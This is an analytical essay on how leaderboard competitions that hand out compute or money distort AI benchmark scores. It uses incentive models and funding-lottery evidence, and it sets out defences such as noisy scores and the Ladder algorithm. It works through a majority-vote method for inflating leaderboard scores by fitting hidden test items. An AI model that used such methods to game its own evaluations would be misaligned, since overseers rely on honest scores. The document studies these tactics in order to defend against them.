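# How leaderboard competitions that allocate resources distort capability and safety evaluation

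## What a leaderboard that allocates resources is, and three ways it misleads

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of a collection of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems on skills such as mathematics, programming and translation, and to look for dangerous knowledge or behaviour. The items used to score a system are called the test set, and they are a sample of the tasks that people care about. For example, people use a model's score on 400 algebra problems to estimate how well it does algebra in general.

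A leaderboard is a published list of systems ranked by score. When it is used only for research, a ranking error does little harm beyond some confusion about which method works best. Errors matter more in an allocation competition, where the organiser uses the ranking to decide who receives computing power, money or a place in the next funded round. Computing power, or compute, here mostly means time on GPUs, the specialised chips on which developers train their models. These rewards give every entrant a reason to raise its score, and there are ways to do that without improving the system.

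### From rank to resources

The South Korean government's national AI model project gives competing teams compute, data and money for researchers. About every six months, it drops the losing teams and moves their resources to the winners. Benchmarks make up 40% of a team's score, expert review 35% and user testing 25%, as Kan, Wang and Patel reported in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026), an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

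Companies offer prizes or jobs through leaderboard contests. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public contest to build the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, and top performers had a chance at a job interview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*. The contest's terms described the leaderboard as "for entertainment purposes only" and left any opportunities to OpenAI's discretion, so a high rank guaranteed nothing. Entrants of any rank could get free computing credits by applying.

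A public ranking with no prize can also attract attention, and sometimes investment, to the models it ranks highly. Two examples are the Intelligence Index, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis gives each model a single score, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In September 2026, Kan and colleagues relied on the Intelligence Index when they called Motif 3, from a Korean startup of fewer than 30 people, the best open-source model from outside China. They were writing partly for investors, but the case is evidence of attention rather than investment. Rank and money are most loosely linked in rankings of this kind, since investors can ignore them.

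### Who decides when governments award compute

South Korea's project is unusual in giving benchmark scores a fixed weight. Elsewhere, public programmes that award compute competitively rely mainly on human reviewers to assess proposals.

Japan's GENIAC programme, run by the economy ministry (METI) and a public research agency (NEDO), subsidises compute for companies and universities that build generative AI models. NEDO's call for proposals, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026), sets out the rules for the fourth round, which had a budget of about 10 billion yen. Ministry officials screen the proposals, NEDO screens them again with a committee of outside experts, and an internal NEDO committee makes the final decision. Reviewers ask whether the applicant has set quantitative targets, such as a benchmark score, that are ambitious for the size of the subsidy but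 still achievable. They also weigh the applicant's record, including its results in earlier GENIAC rounds, and add marks for trials with user companies. METI announced the sixteen winning projects in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

One earlier GENIAC project included a small allocation competition. In 2024 the University of Tokyo put about 200 graduates of its course on language models into seven teams. The teams competed to build models of 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the best team went on to build a larger one. The official summary of results, NEDO's *多様な日本語能力の向上を目指した公開型の基盤モデル開発・事業成果概要*, gives no rule for picking the best team.

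In the European Union, a panel chose the winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, a contest for small and medium-sized companies that opened in November 2023. Up to four proposals could each win €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on a European supercomputer, according to AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*. The contest drew 94 proposals. The fifth-ranked one, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, at first fell one place below the cutoff, the rank that separates funded entrants from the rest. The organisers then found extra capacity and gave it 800,000 hours, 60% less than the full award, as the EU's research news service CORDIS reported in *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

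A successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, offered a single winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The consortium had not yet built the model it proposed, so there was no benchmark score to rank. However, applicants had to show that they had previously developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026).

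Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, runs the contest closest to the Korean format, but it awards money instead of chips. Up to ten teams receive as much as €3 million each, up to six that advance receive as much as €8 million, and up to three finalists receive as much as €15.5 million. After every stage, a jury of researchers, founders and investors reviews the results and judges which teams show the most potential for a breakthrough, according to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*.

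Even the South Korean government uses proposals to allocate its more general support. It is buying 13,000 GPUs, partly for the national model project, and universities and companies apply for time on them through a common platform where officials evaluate proposals. An OECD database entry, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), describes this arrangement.

Benchmark scores still affect awards decided by a panel. Reviewers who judge an applicant's record will often look at its earlier models' scores, and if those are inflated, the developer will seem more capable than it is. Inflated scores distort these awards less than they distort awards made by a formula with a 40% benchmark weight.

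### What a score is made of

An entrant's score can be written as a sum:

**score = general ability + test-specific gain + luck**

General ability is the average score the system would get across the whole range of tasks that the test set represents. Test-specific gain is the extra score it earns on these particular items, or on this style of item, but would not earn across the rest of the range. Luck is the slight chance variation in a single test's score that comes from which questions were drawn and which run of the model was scored. Over many tests, luck averages out to zero, provided nobody chooses which results to show.

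Adaptive overfitting and leakage both affect the middle term. In adaptive overfitting, an entrant uses feedback from earlier submissions to fit the test items, keeping every change that raises the score, even if it doesn't improve performance on the task in general. Leakage occurs when test questions, answers or clues to them reach the entrant or its training data. Selective reporting exploits luck, because a developer publishes the favourable results and leaves out the others. One example is best-of-N selection, in which a developer tests N versions of a model and reports only the top score.

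An invented contest shows the sizes involved. The test set has 400 questions. Entrant A would answer 62% of all such questions correctly and entrant B 60%, so A is the better system. A tests one model once and reports the result. B's score comes about differently:

- Twenty of the 400 questions have leaked into B's training data with their answers. B gets all 20 right, and 60% of the other 380, which is 228. The total of 248 is 62% of 400, so leakage has added 2 points.
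- By resubmitting and watching the leaderboard, B finds changes that turn four more wrong answers into right ones and help nowhere else. Four questions out of 400 are worth 1 point.
- B makes five versions of equal ability and reports the best. For a system near 60%, the standard deviation of a score on 400 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), about 2.4 points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which adds about 2.8 points.

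| Expected score, in points | Entrant A | Entrant B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Gain from leakage | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gain from adaptive overfitting | 0 | 1.0 |
| Luck, after any selection | 0 | 2.8 |
| Published score | 62.0 | 65.8 |

The weaker system leads by almost four points. The calculation somewhat overstates B's score, because versions from one developer tend to get the same questions right. Their luck is therefore partly shared, and choosing the best of them adds less than 2.8 points.

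The organiser sees only the bottom row, and no single remedy corrects all the rows above it. Using 1,600 questions instead of 400 would halve the standard deviation and reduce the gain from reporting the best of five to about 1.4 points. But if 5% of the questions still leaked, leakage would add 2 points regardless of the test's length. A fresh test set, with new items made by the same procedure, would remove the gains from both leakage and overfitting, and a single run of B would score about 60% on it. Even a fresh set can miss targeted training, which the press calls "benchmaxxing". A model trained on data made to resemble a benchmark, without containing its items, may do better on new questions in the same style but no better on the wider range of tasks.

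### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The general problem is older than AI leaderboards. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was writing about British monetary policy, where the relation between interest rates and the quantity of money had looked dependable until officials tried to use it to set policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased him in the better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

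In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about public programmes that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was effectively leakage. Private contractors in Texarkana were paid according to how much schoolchildren's test scores rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

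Goodhart's and Campbell's laws give the direction of the distortion but not its size. An organiser cannot use them to work out whether a prize of a thousand GPUs will inflate scores by half a point or by ten, or whether the distortion will begin with an entrant's tenth submission or its ten-thousandth.

The laws also don't establish whether the ranking will be wrong. If every entrant gained three points from leaked questions, the scores would be inflated but the order would stay the same. B overtakes A only when B's combined advantage in test-specific gain and luck is larger than A's advantage in general ability. A small distortion can therefore reorder closely matched entrants, while a clear leader can stay first despite a good deal of cheating. To judge how vulnerable their ranking is, organisers need estimates of general ability, test-specific gain and luck.

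### How an early advantage compounds

A wrong ranking on an ordinary leaderboard lasts until somebody runs a better test. When the leaderboard also allocates resources, the entrants wrongly ranked higher get more resources, which then make them more capable than the others.

Suppose that B wins the first round of the invented contest and receives compute that raises its general ability from 60 to 63, while A stays at 62. The second round is clean, with 400 new questions and one run each. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and B, now one point better, finishes first about 61% of the time. If A had received the compute instead, its ability would be 65 to B's 60, and B would win about 7% of the time. The three-point gain is an assumption, but any sizeable benefit from the prize would also improve the first-round winner's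 chances in the second round.

The mistake also becomes hard to find afterwards, because by the second round B really is the stronger system. An auditor who tested both systems on fresh questions at that point would conclude that the first award had been correct. Only a test of the models as they were at the time of the award could show otherwise. If the rules eliminate A, there may be no later version of A to compare.

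Several of the programmes above build this kind of advantage into their rules. A team that completes all three stages of the German contest can receive up to €26.5 million, while one that leaves after the first can receive at most €3 million. GENIAC's reviewers consider results from earlier rounds, which applicants may have achieved with GENIAC's compute. Only developers who could already afford to work at the scale of 100 billion parameters can meet the Frontier AI Grand Challenge's entry condition.

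Organisers can fairly reply that concentrating compute is the purpose. Training a large model takes more compute than an even split among ten teams would provide, and if the ranking is right, the same compounding speeds up the team that deserves it. Extra compute also does not always decide the next round. Kan and colleagues put the total compute cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million, and it ranked above the best open models from Nvidia and from Thinking Machines, an American startup that had raised $2 billion in its first funding round, on the Artificial Analysis index. This is only one case, and the evidence for it itself comes from a public leaderboard.

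## Deciding how sharply the reward follows the ranking

The organiser of an allocation competition must decide how much more compute a high-scoring team receives than a lower-scoring one. It can give all the compute to the winner, divide it almost evenly, or choose something in between. This decision determines how much an entrant gains from each extra point, and so how far it will go to get one. Two models from labour economics help quantify this. Economists built them to explain wages, but a government allocating GPUs is in a similar position to an employer who can't directly observe how well people work.

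### When the test covers only part of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills that standardised exams test and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

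In the model, the worker divides effort among the tasks at some personal cost. The employer sees imperfect measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate for the measured task is:

**reward per unit of measured work = B₁ − B₂ × d**

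B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is one half, the best rate is 4, although each extra unit of measured work is worth 10. If d is 1 instead, the formula gives −2, and the employer does best to offer no bonus. When doing more measured work also increases the amount of unmeasured work, d is negative and the rate should be higher than 10.

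Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for jobs that are worthless unless the worker spends some time on an unmeasured task. If the worker can switch effort freely between tasks, any positive bonus leads them to put all their effort into the measured task, so fixed pay is best, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

For an AI developer, the measured task is raising a benchmark score. The unmeasured tasks include making the model reliable in everyday use and improving abilities that the test set leaves out. Test-specific gains are closer to manipulation of the performance measure, which Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss in a footnote. In that case, the employer has to weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the genuine work that the bonus encourages.

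The equivalent of fixed pay would be an equal grant to every eligible team. That removes the reason to chase points, but it doesn't help the organiser choose among applicants, a problem that doesn't arise in a model with one worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe two ways to manage with weak bonuses. The employer can restrict what the worker does, or can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An organiser could take the second approach by offering a prize for something easy to measure, such as a model's speed, and using ordinary grants to fund work that is harder to judge.

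Researchers have recently begun applying this kind of model to AI benchmarks. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses it to study how to combine a benchmark's items into one score. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who face the same evaluation and divide costly resources among several capabilities, and examines whether their LLMs become more alike or more specialised.

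### When pay depends on rank

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed contests in which the employer fixes the prizes in advance and the margin of victory doesn't matter. Each contestant's output is the level of skill it has paid to acquire, plus luck. Skill becomes more expensive as the level rises. Two equal contestants will each keep investing until:

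**cost of one more unit of skill = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g(0)**

The term g(0) is how much one more unit of skill raises a contestant's chance of winning when the contestants are evenly matched. If luck varies widely, a small improvement rarely changes the result, so g(0) is small and the employer needs a larger prize gap to get the same effort.

Lazear and Rosen found that, for workers who don't mind risk, the right prize gap produces the same investment as paying for each unit of output. A fixed standard, with one payment for reaching it and a lower one for falling short, can do the same. Ranking has an advantage over a fixed standard when an error affects everyone alike. If a test is unusually hard, all scores fall together and the ranking stays the same, whereas a pass mark of 70 might leave nobody eligible for funding.

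The favourable result depends on the employer wanting the output. On a leaderboard, a point gained by fitting the test counts as much as a point gained through general ability. In the model, two equal contestants invest the same amount, and each still has an even chance of winning. The organiser benefits if they both spent the money on better models, but gains nothing if they both spent it on fitting the test.

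### The value of one extra point

Lazear and Rosen's formula can be used to calculate how much compute an extra point is worth to a team. In a hypothetical example, a team is exactly on the cutoff, so it has an even chance of surviving, and survival is worth 100 units of compute. The difference between the team's score and the score it has to beat is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points.

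The height of that distribution at its centre is 1 / (4 × √(2π)), or about 0.10. One extra point therefore raises the team's chance of survival from 50% to about 60%, and is worth about 10 units. That value falls to about 6 units for a team 4 points from the cutoff on either side, and to 1.3 units for a team 8 points away.

A more precise test concentrates this pressure on fewer teams and makes it stronger for them. If the organiser halves the standard deviation to 2 points, a team on the cutoff gains 20 units from an extra point, while a team 4 points away gains only 2.7.

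Suppose a developer can use a week of work to add either 1 point of general ability or 2 points of test-specific gain. General ability also makes a better product, which the developer values at 6 units per point outside the competition. At the cutoff, a week spent on general ability is worth 10 + 6 = 16 units and a week spent on fitting the test is worth 2 × 10 = 20, so the developer does better by fitting the test.

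If a point were worth only 5 units, a week spent on general ability would bring 11 units and a week spent fitting the test would bring 10. The developer would then choose to work on general ability, as the organiser wants, without any change to the test. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in the reward can shift a team's effort from one kind of work to the other.

### Gambling below the cutoff, and doing it all again

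A team below the cutoff loses nothing by falling further behind, so it has a reason to submit a risky entry, such as a model trained with an untried method that might do very well or very badly. Suppose the team expects to finish 4 points short. With the usual standard deviation of 4 points, its chance of making the cutoff is about 16%. An entry that doubles the standard deviation to 8 raises the chance to 31%. Even if the risky entry is 2 points worse on average, the chance is 23%, so the team still prefers it to the model with the higher expected score.

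A team 4 points above the cutoff has the opposite incentive, since the same gamble would lower its chance of survival from 84% to 69%. Lazear and Rosen leave this behaviour out by assuming that contestants can't choose how much their results vary.

An organiser who wants unusual research may welcome risky entries, because a team that tries a risky new method sometimes discovers a good one. But the organiser sees one score, and can't easily tell a successful method from a lucky result.

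Repeated elimination rounds make surviving an early cutoff more valuable, because a survivor can also compete for later awards. Suppose there are three cutoffs, survival is worth 100 units of compute each time, and a team expects even odds at each later cutoff. Surviving the first is then worth 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 units. One extra point is worth about 17 units to a team on the first cutoff, 15 on the second and 10 on the last.

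Repeated eliminations, as in South Korea's programme, also put pressure to chase points on more teams than a single contest would. Once the weakest entrants have gone, the next cutoff falls among the survivors, so a team that was comfortably above the first cutoff may be close to the next. The pressure returns with every round, whereas with a one-off award it ends when the organiser hands over the chips.

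### Comparing the reward rules

The next table applies five rules to an invented competition that gives away 400 units of compute. As before, differences between scores have a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Rule | How the 400 units are divided | Value of one extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | All to first place | About 40 units for a team level with one rival for first |
| Cutoff | 100 each to the top four | About 10 units on the cutoff |
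| Tiered | 160, 120, 80 and 40 to the top four | About 4 units at each boundary |
| Proportional | Shared among four teams according to score | About 1 unit for a team near 70 |
| Part-lottery | Four awards of 100, with the odds of funding rising evenly across 20 points | 5 units anywhere in the band |

A winner-take-all reward puts intense pressure on the leading teams and almost none on teams far behind, which can only gamble or give up. Adding categories creates more first places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers who benefit only from topping a leaderboard, with the possibility of separate leaderboards for groups such as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer may then submit a model that has no chance of coming first overall because it could win its category.

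Tiers replace one large drop in reward with several smaller ones. More teams will be near a boundary, but each has less to gain by crossing it.

If 400 units are divided in proportion to score, four teams on 70 points receive 100 units each. If one team reaches 71, it receives 400 × 71/281, or 101.1 units. This rule removes most of the pressure to gain an extra point, but also most of the difference in reward between good and bad entrants. Teams scoring 80, 70, 70 and 60 would receive about 114, 100, 100 and 86 units.

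An organiser can make proportional sharing steeper by counting only the points above a baseline. If the four teams near 70 share the compute in proportion to their points above 60, an extra point is worth about 7.5 units. Proportional sharing also rewards a developer for entering twice, so the organiser would need to limit each developer to one entry. Otherwise, a developer with two of five entries, all scoring 70, would collect 160 units instead of 100.

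The part-lottery spreads 100 units evenly over 20 points, so each point is worth 5 units. That is half what a point is worth to a team at an ordinary cutoff, but it applies to more teams. Teams within about 4.7 points of the old cutoff have less reason to chase points than before, while teams further out in the band have more.

A simpler lottery gives every team in the tie band the same odds. An extra point is then worth very little in the middle of the band, but the odds still jump at each edge. If half of the tied teams win, the odds rise from 0 to 50% at the lower edge and from 50% to 100% at the upper edge. With scores as noisy as in the example, a point is worth about 5 units at either edge. Lotteries therefore reduce the incentive to inflate scores but don't remove it.

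### What research funders have found with lotteries

The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, draws lots only when it can't separate proposals near the funding cutoff. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) explains how to find those proposals. Panel members score each one, and a statistical model corrects for strict and generous scorers. The model then estimates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good.

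The budget sets a provisional cutoff on this list. A proposal enters the draw if the range with a 50% chance of containing its true rank includes the cutoff. Heyard and colleagues, several of whom worked for the SNSF, describe the 50% figure as "a political choice" that keeps the draws small. They tried the method on 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed for the February 2020 call. Three panels would have needed no draw. In each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a draw for two awards.

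The SNSF has allowed draws in all its funding schemes since 2021. When draws were first used for ordinary project grants, they affected 9 of 278 proposals, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Staff put numbered slips into capsules, film the draw and tell applicants when a draw decided their result. The SNSF reported that applicants in its pilot had generally accepted such decisions.

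The consultancy CultureBase later examined 3,137 proposals and surveyed applicants and reviewers. Its *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) found that an average of 6% of submitted proposals had entered a draw. If the SNSF had simply ranked proposals by their average scores, it would have funded about 40% of the drawn proposals, rejected 45% and left the rest tied. For proposals outside the draw, the two methods gave almost identical results.

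Most applicants, reviewers and panel members supported the draws in principle, though members of the SNSF's research council were more sceptical. Several panel members thought 5–10% was a suitable share but believed the real figure might be 25–33%. An organiser who uses a lottery would do well to publish how many entrants it affects.

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 it has awarded grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among the applications it judges good enough to fund, which are about 60% of the total. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%.

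Some of that growth might have happened without the lottery. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships that kept the old method. They attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, fewer than the raw counts suggest, since the scheme runs two rounds a year. One of the three works for the Academy.

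The Academy also expects applicants to spend less time polishing their proposals, because improving an application beyond the threshold gains them nothing. This effect matters most for a leaderboard, but the evidence for it is weak. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* presents it as a hoped-for benefit, and neither the Swiss evaluation nor the study of British applicants measured it. The Academy also considers the method well suited to awarding many small grants, but a contest among a few teams for thousands of GPUs doesn't fit that description.

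A draw can also help an organiser measure whether early awards compound, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. The British Academy has commissioned researchers to compare the later careers of the winners and losers of its draws. A compute programme could make the same comparison to see how much of a funded team's later lead came from the chips. With only two winners and two losers per round, it would take many rounds to learn much.

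### When a steep reward is worth the distortion

Steep rewards can attract strong entrants. Suppose a leading developer would spend 150 units' worth of staff time and compute to take part. It will enter if it expects to win 400 units under a winner-take-all rule, but if it expects only 114 units from proportional sharing, it will stay away and the organizers will choose among weaker teams.

Lazear and Rosen partly support this argument. When contestants know their own ability and the organiser doesn't, weaker ones prefer to join the contest meant for stronger ones. A large enough gap between the prizes can keep the weaker ones out, but it also makes the stronger ones invest too much. Lazear and Rosen think sorting contestants by credentials and past performance is more practical. Increasing all the prizes would also attract entrants without raising the value of an extra point, but it would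 cost the organiser more.

The other argument is that scarce chips should be concentrated. If a useful training run takes 300 units, dividing 400 units equally among four teams produces no useful model. This justifies large awards, but the odds of winning one don't have to depend sharply on the score. An organiser could give all 400 units to one team, chosen by lot from two closely matched finalists.

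Choosing by rank is better than drawing lots only to the extent that it picks the stronger team more often. Suppose that each point of general ability adds 2% to the resulting model's value, and that no team's score is inflated by fitting the test. If one team is 2 points better than the other, choosing by rank picks it 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw. On average, this adds less than 1% more to the model's value than a draw would. If the gap is 8 points, choosing by rank picks the better team 98% of the time and adds nearly 8%. A steep rule is much easier to justify when one team is clearly ahead, provided the lead doesn't come from fitting the test.

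A steeper reward also requires a test that is harder to exploit. In the earlier example, a week spent fitting the test brought 2 points. If the organiser could reduce this to 1.2 points, a team facing an ordinary cutoff would gain more from improving general ability, which would be worth 16 units a week compared with 12 for fitting the test. Under winner-take-all, where a point is worth 40 units, fitting the test would still be worth slightly more, at 48 units a week compared with 46.

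## Limiting submissions and what the leaderboard reveals

The examples so far assumed that a developer can gain a point or two by fitting the test. One way is to submit many versions and learn from their scores. The possible gain then depends on how many entries the organiser will score and how much it tells entrants about the results. Statisticians have worked out how far this feedback can push a score above the model's true performance, starting from the case in which entrants get no feedback.

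### Models chosen in advance

Suppose developers submit k models, all finished before anyone has seen a score, and the organiser tests each on the same n items. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score differs by more than ε from its average over all such items. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models is off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives:

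**largest error = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )**

For 1,000 models and a failure probability of 5%, 2k/δ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.6. With 1,000 items the largest error is √(10.6/2,000), or 7.3 percentage points. With 10,000 items it is √(10.6/20,000), or 2.3 points.

| Models fixed in advance | Largest error, 1,000 items | Largest error, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
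| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |

The number of models matters little because it enters the error bound only through a logarithm. If entrants finished all their models in advance, an organiser with 10,000 test items could accept a million models and still trust every score to within 3 points.

### Why the bound fails once entrants see scores

An entrant on a public leaderboard sees the score of one submission before preparing the next. The final model therefore depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score.

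The bound has to cover every model the entrant might have submitted if the scores had been different, as well as the 1,000 it did submit. Suppose an entrant learns only whether each submission scored above or below 50%. After 1,000 submissions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final model. Setting k to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 1,000 in the formula raises the largest error on 10,000 items from 2.3 points to 18.7.

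That figure is an upper limit, and an entrant might fall far short of it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) described a simple attack that gets more than a third of the way there.

### The majority-vote attack

Take a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, with as many yes answers as no, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject. In a slightly strengthened version of the attack, the entrant does the following:

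1. It fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random and submits them all.
2. It keeps each sheet that scored above 50%. If a sheet scored below 50%, it reverses every answer, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
3. For each question, it gives the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now give, and submits the result.

A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the sheets average about 50.4% after the reversals. This means that, on average, about 504 of the 1,000 sheets are right on any one question. The number of correct sheets varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 16, so the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above 500. The majority is right when more than 500 sheets are right, which happens on about 60% of the questions.

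The entrant has gained 10 points but would still score 50% on new questions. If it had submitted its best random sheet, it would have scored about 51.6%. The attack does much better because it uses a little information from every sheet. In Blum and Hardt's original version, the entrant discards the sheets that scored below 50%. About 500 remain, and their majority vote scores about 57%.

The inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the same 1,000 random sheets would produce a score of about 79%.

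A similar method works for real entrants, who start with capable models. Suppose a developer has two models that each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions. The developer can build many combinations, each choosing at random which model answers which question, and then take a majority vote among those that score better. The next table gives the expected gain when the developer also reverses the choices in the combinations that score worse.

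| Scored submissions | Gain on a 10,000-item test | Gain on a 1,000-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 point | 3.1 points |
| 300 | 2.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.3 points |
| 3,000 | 6.7 points | 10.0 points |

On fresh questions, the combined system would still score 80%. In the earlier example, where a cutoff decides who gets 100 units of compute, a 2.4-point gain would be worth about 23 units to a team at the cutoff.

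### Noisy answers

The attack works because each exact score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that an organiser can limit this by adding random noise to the scores.

Their method draws on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. A procedure is differentially private if replacing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. In a competition, the test items take the place of the people. If the published scores hardly depend on any particular item, an entrant can't use them to fit particular items. This holds whatever it does with the scores afterwards, so the organiser needn't predict the entrant's strategy.

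Suppose the organiser of the yes-or-no contest adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score. Random sheets differ by only about 0.5 points, so the entrant now often keeps a bad sheet or reverses a good one. After 1,000 submissions, its final sheet scores about 52.4% instead of 60%, and it would need about 17 times as many submissions to reach 60%. The drawback is that honest entrants also see scores that are typically off by a couple of points.

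Dwork and colleagues compared how many questions about a dataset an analyst can safely ask under different methods. For a fixed accuracy:

- With exact answers, the safe number grows in proportion to n, the number of items.
- With independent noise added to each answer, it grows roughly with n². A test ten times as long supports about a hundred times as many submissions.
- A more elaborate method allows a number that grows almost exponentially with n, but its running time makes it impractical for data with many attributes.

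Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, later proved that no efficient method can accurately answer about n³ questions when each may depend on the earlier answers. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n². Adding noise already achieves this, so a practical method can't do much better in general.

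In the proofs, an analyst who knows the population the data came from uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample, then asks a question on which that sample is unrepresentative. The questions come from a variant of a code that film distributors could use to trace pirated copies to the subscribers who leaked them. The results also rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Steinke and Ullman proved that the same limit holds without that assumption once the data have on the order of n² attributes, even for a method with unlimited computing power.

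### The reusable holdout

A holdout set is data that an analyst sets aside to check a model after training. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues described Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst use the same holdout set many times. It reveals information about the holdout set only when the analyst's own estimate is wrong.

Suppose the organiser sets a threshold of 3 points and a budget of 20 corrections. An entrant submits a model that scores 80% on its training data. The algorithm compares this with the model's score on the hidden items, adding a little noise to the threshold:

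- If the hidden score is 79%, the gap is below the threshold. The reply is 80%, the figure the entrant already had.
- If the hidden score is 74%, the gap is above the threshold. The reply is 74% plus a little noise, and the budget falls to 19.

When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering. An entrant whose own estimates are accurate learns almost nothing about the hidden items and can keep checking models. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n².

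AI developers often train on different data, so an organiser may have no common training score to compare with. The guarantee holds wherever the first estimate comes from, so a competition could instead ask each entrant to predict its score and correct only the predictions that are badly wrong. This would tell honest developers whether their internal tests are reliable, but it wouldn't produce a public ranking.

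### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm, the Ladder, specifically for leaderboards. They observed that a leaderboard only has to report each team's best result accurately, so the organiser can keep quiet about everything else. For each team, the Ladder works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 point.
2. It scores each new submission on the hidden items and compares the result with the team's displayed score.
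3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the organiser displays it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same, and the team learns nothing about how close it came.

| Submission | Score on the hidden items | Score needed for an update | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | None | 61% |
| 2 | 61.8% | Above 62% | 61% |
| 3 | 62.4% | Above 62% | 62% |
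| 4 | 59.9% | Above 63% | 62% |
| 5 | 62.9% | Above 63% | 62% |
| 6 | 64.6% | Above 63% | 65% |

The team can't tell from the fourth reply whether its model was slightly better than the third or much worse. Random answer sheets for 10,000 yes-or-no questions seldom score above 51% and very rarely above 52%. After 1,000 such sheets, the display would almost certainly read 51%, and the entrant would have too few informative replies for a useful majority vote.

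The mathematical guarantee comes from counting possible sequences of replies, as in the example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Scores lie between 0 and 100%, so a display that moves up by at least one step can change only a limited number of times. A sequence of 1,000 replies with a handful of changes has far fewer possible forms than a sequence of 1,000 free choices. With a suitable step size, Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most a constant times:

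**( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)**

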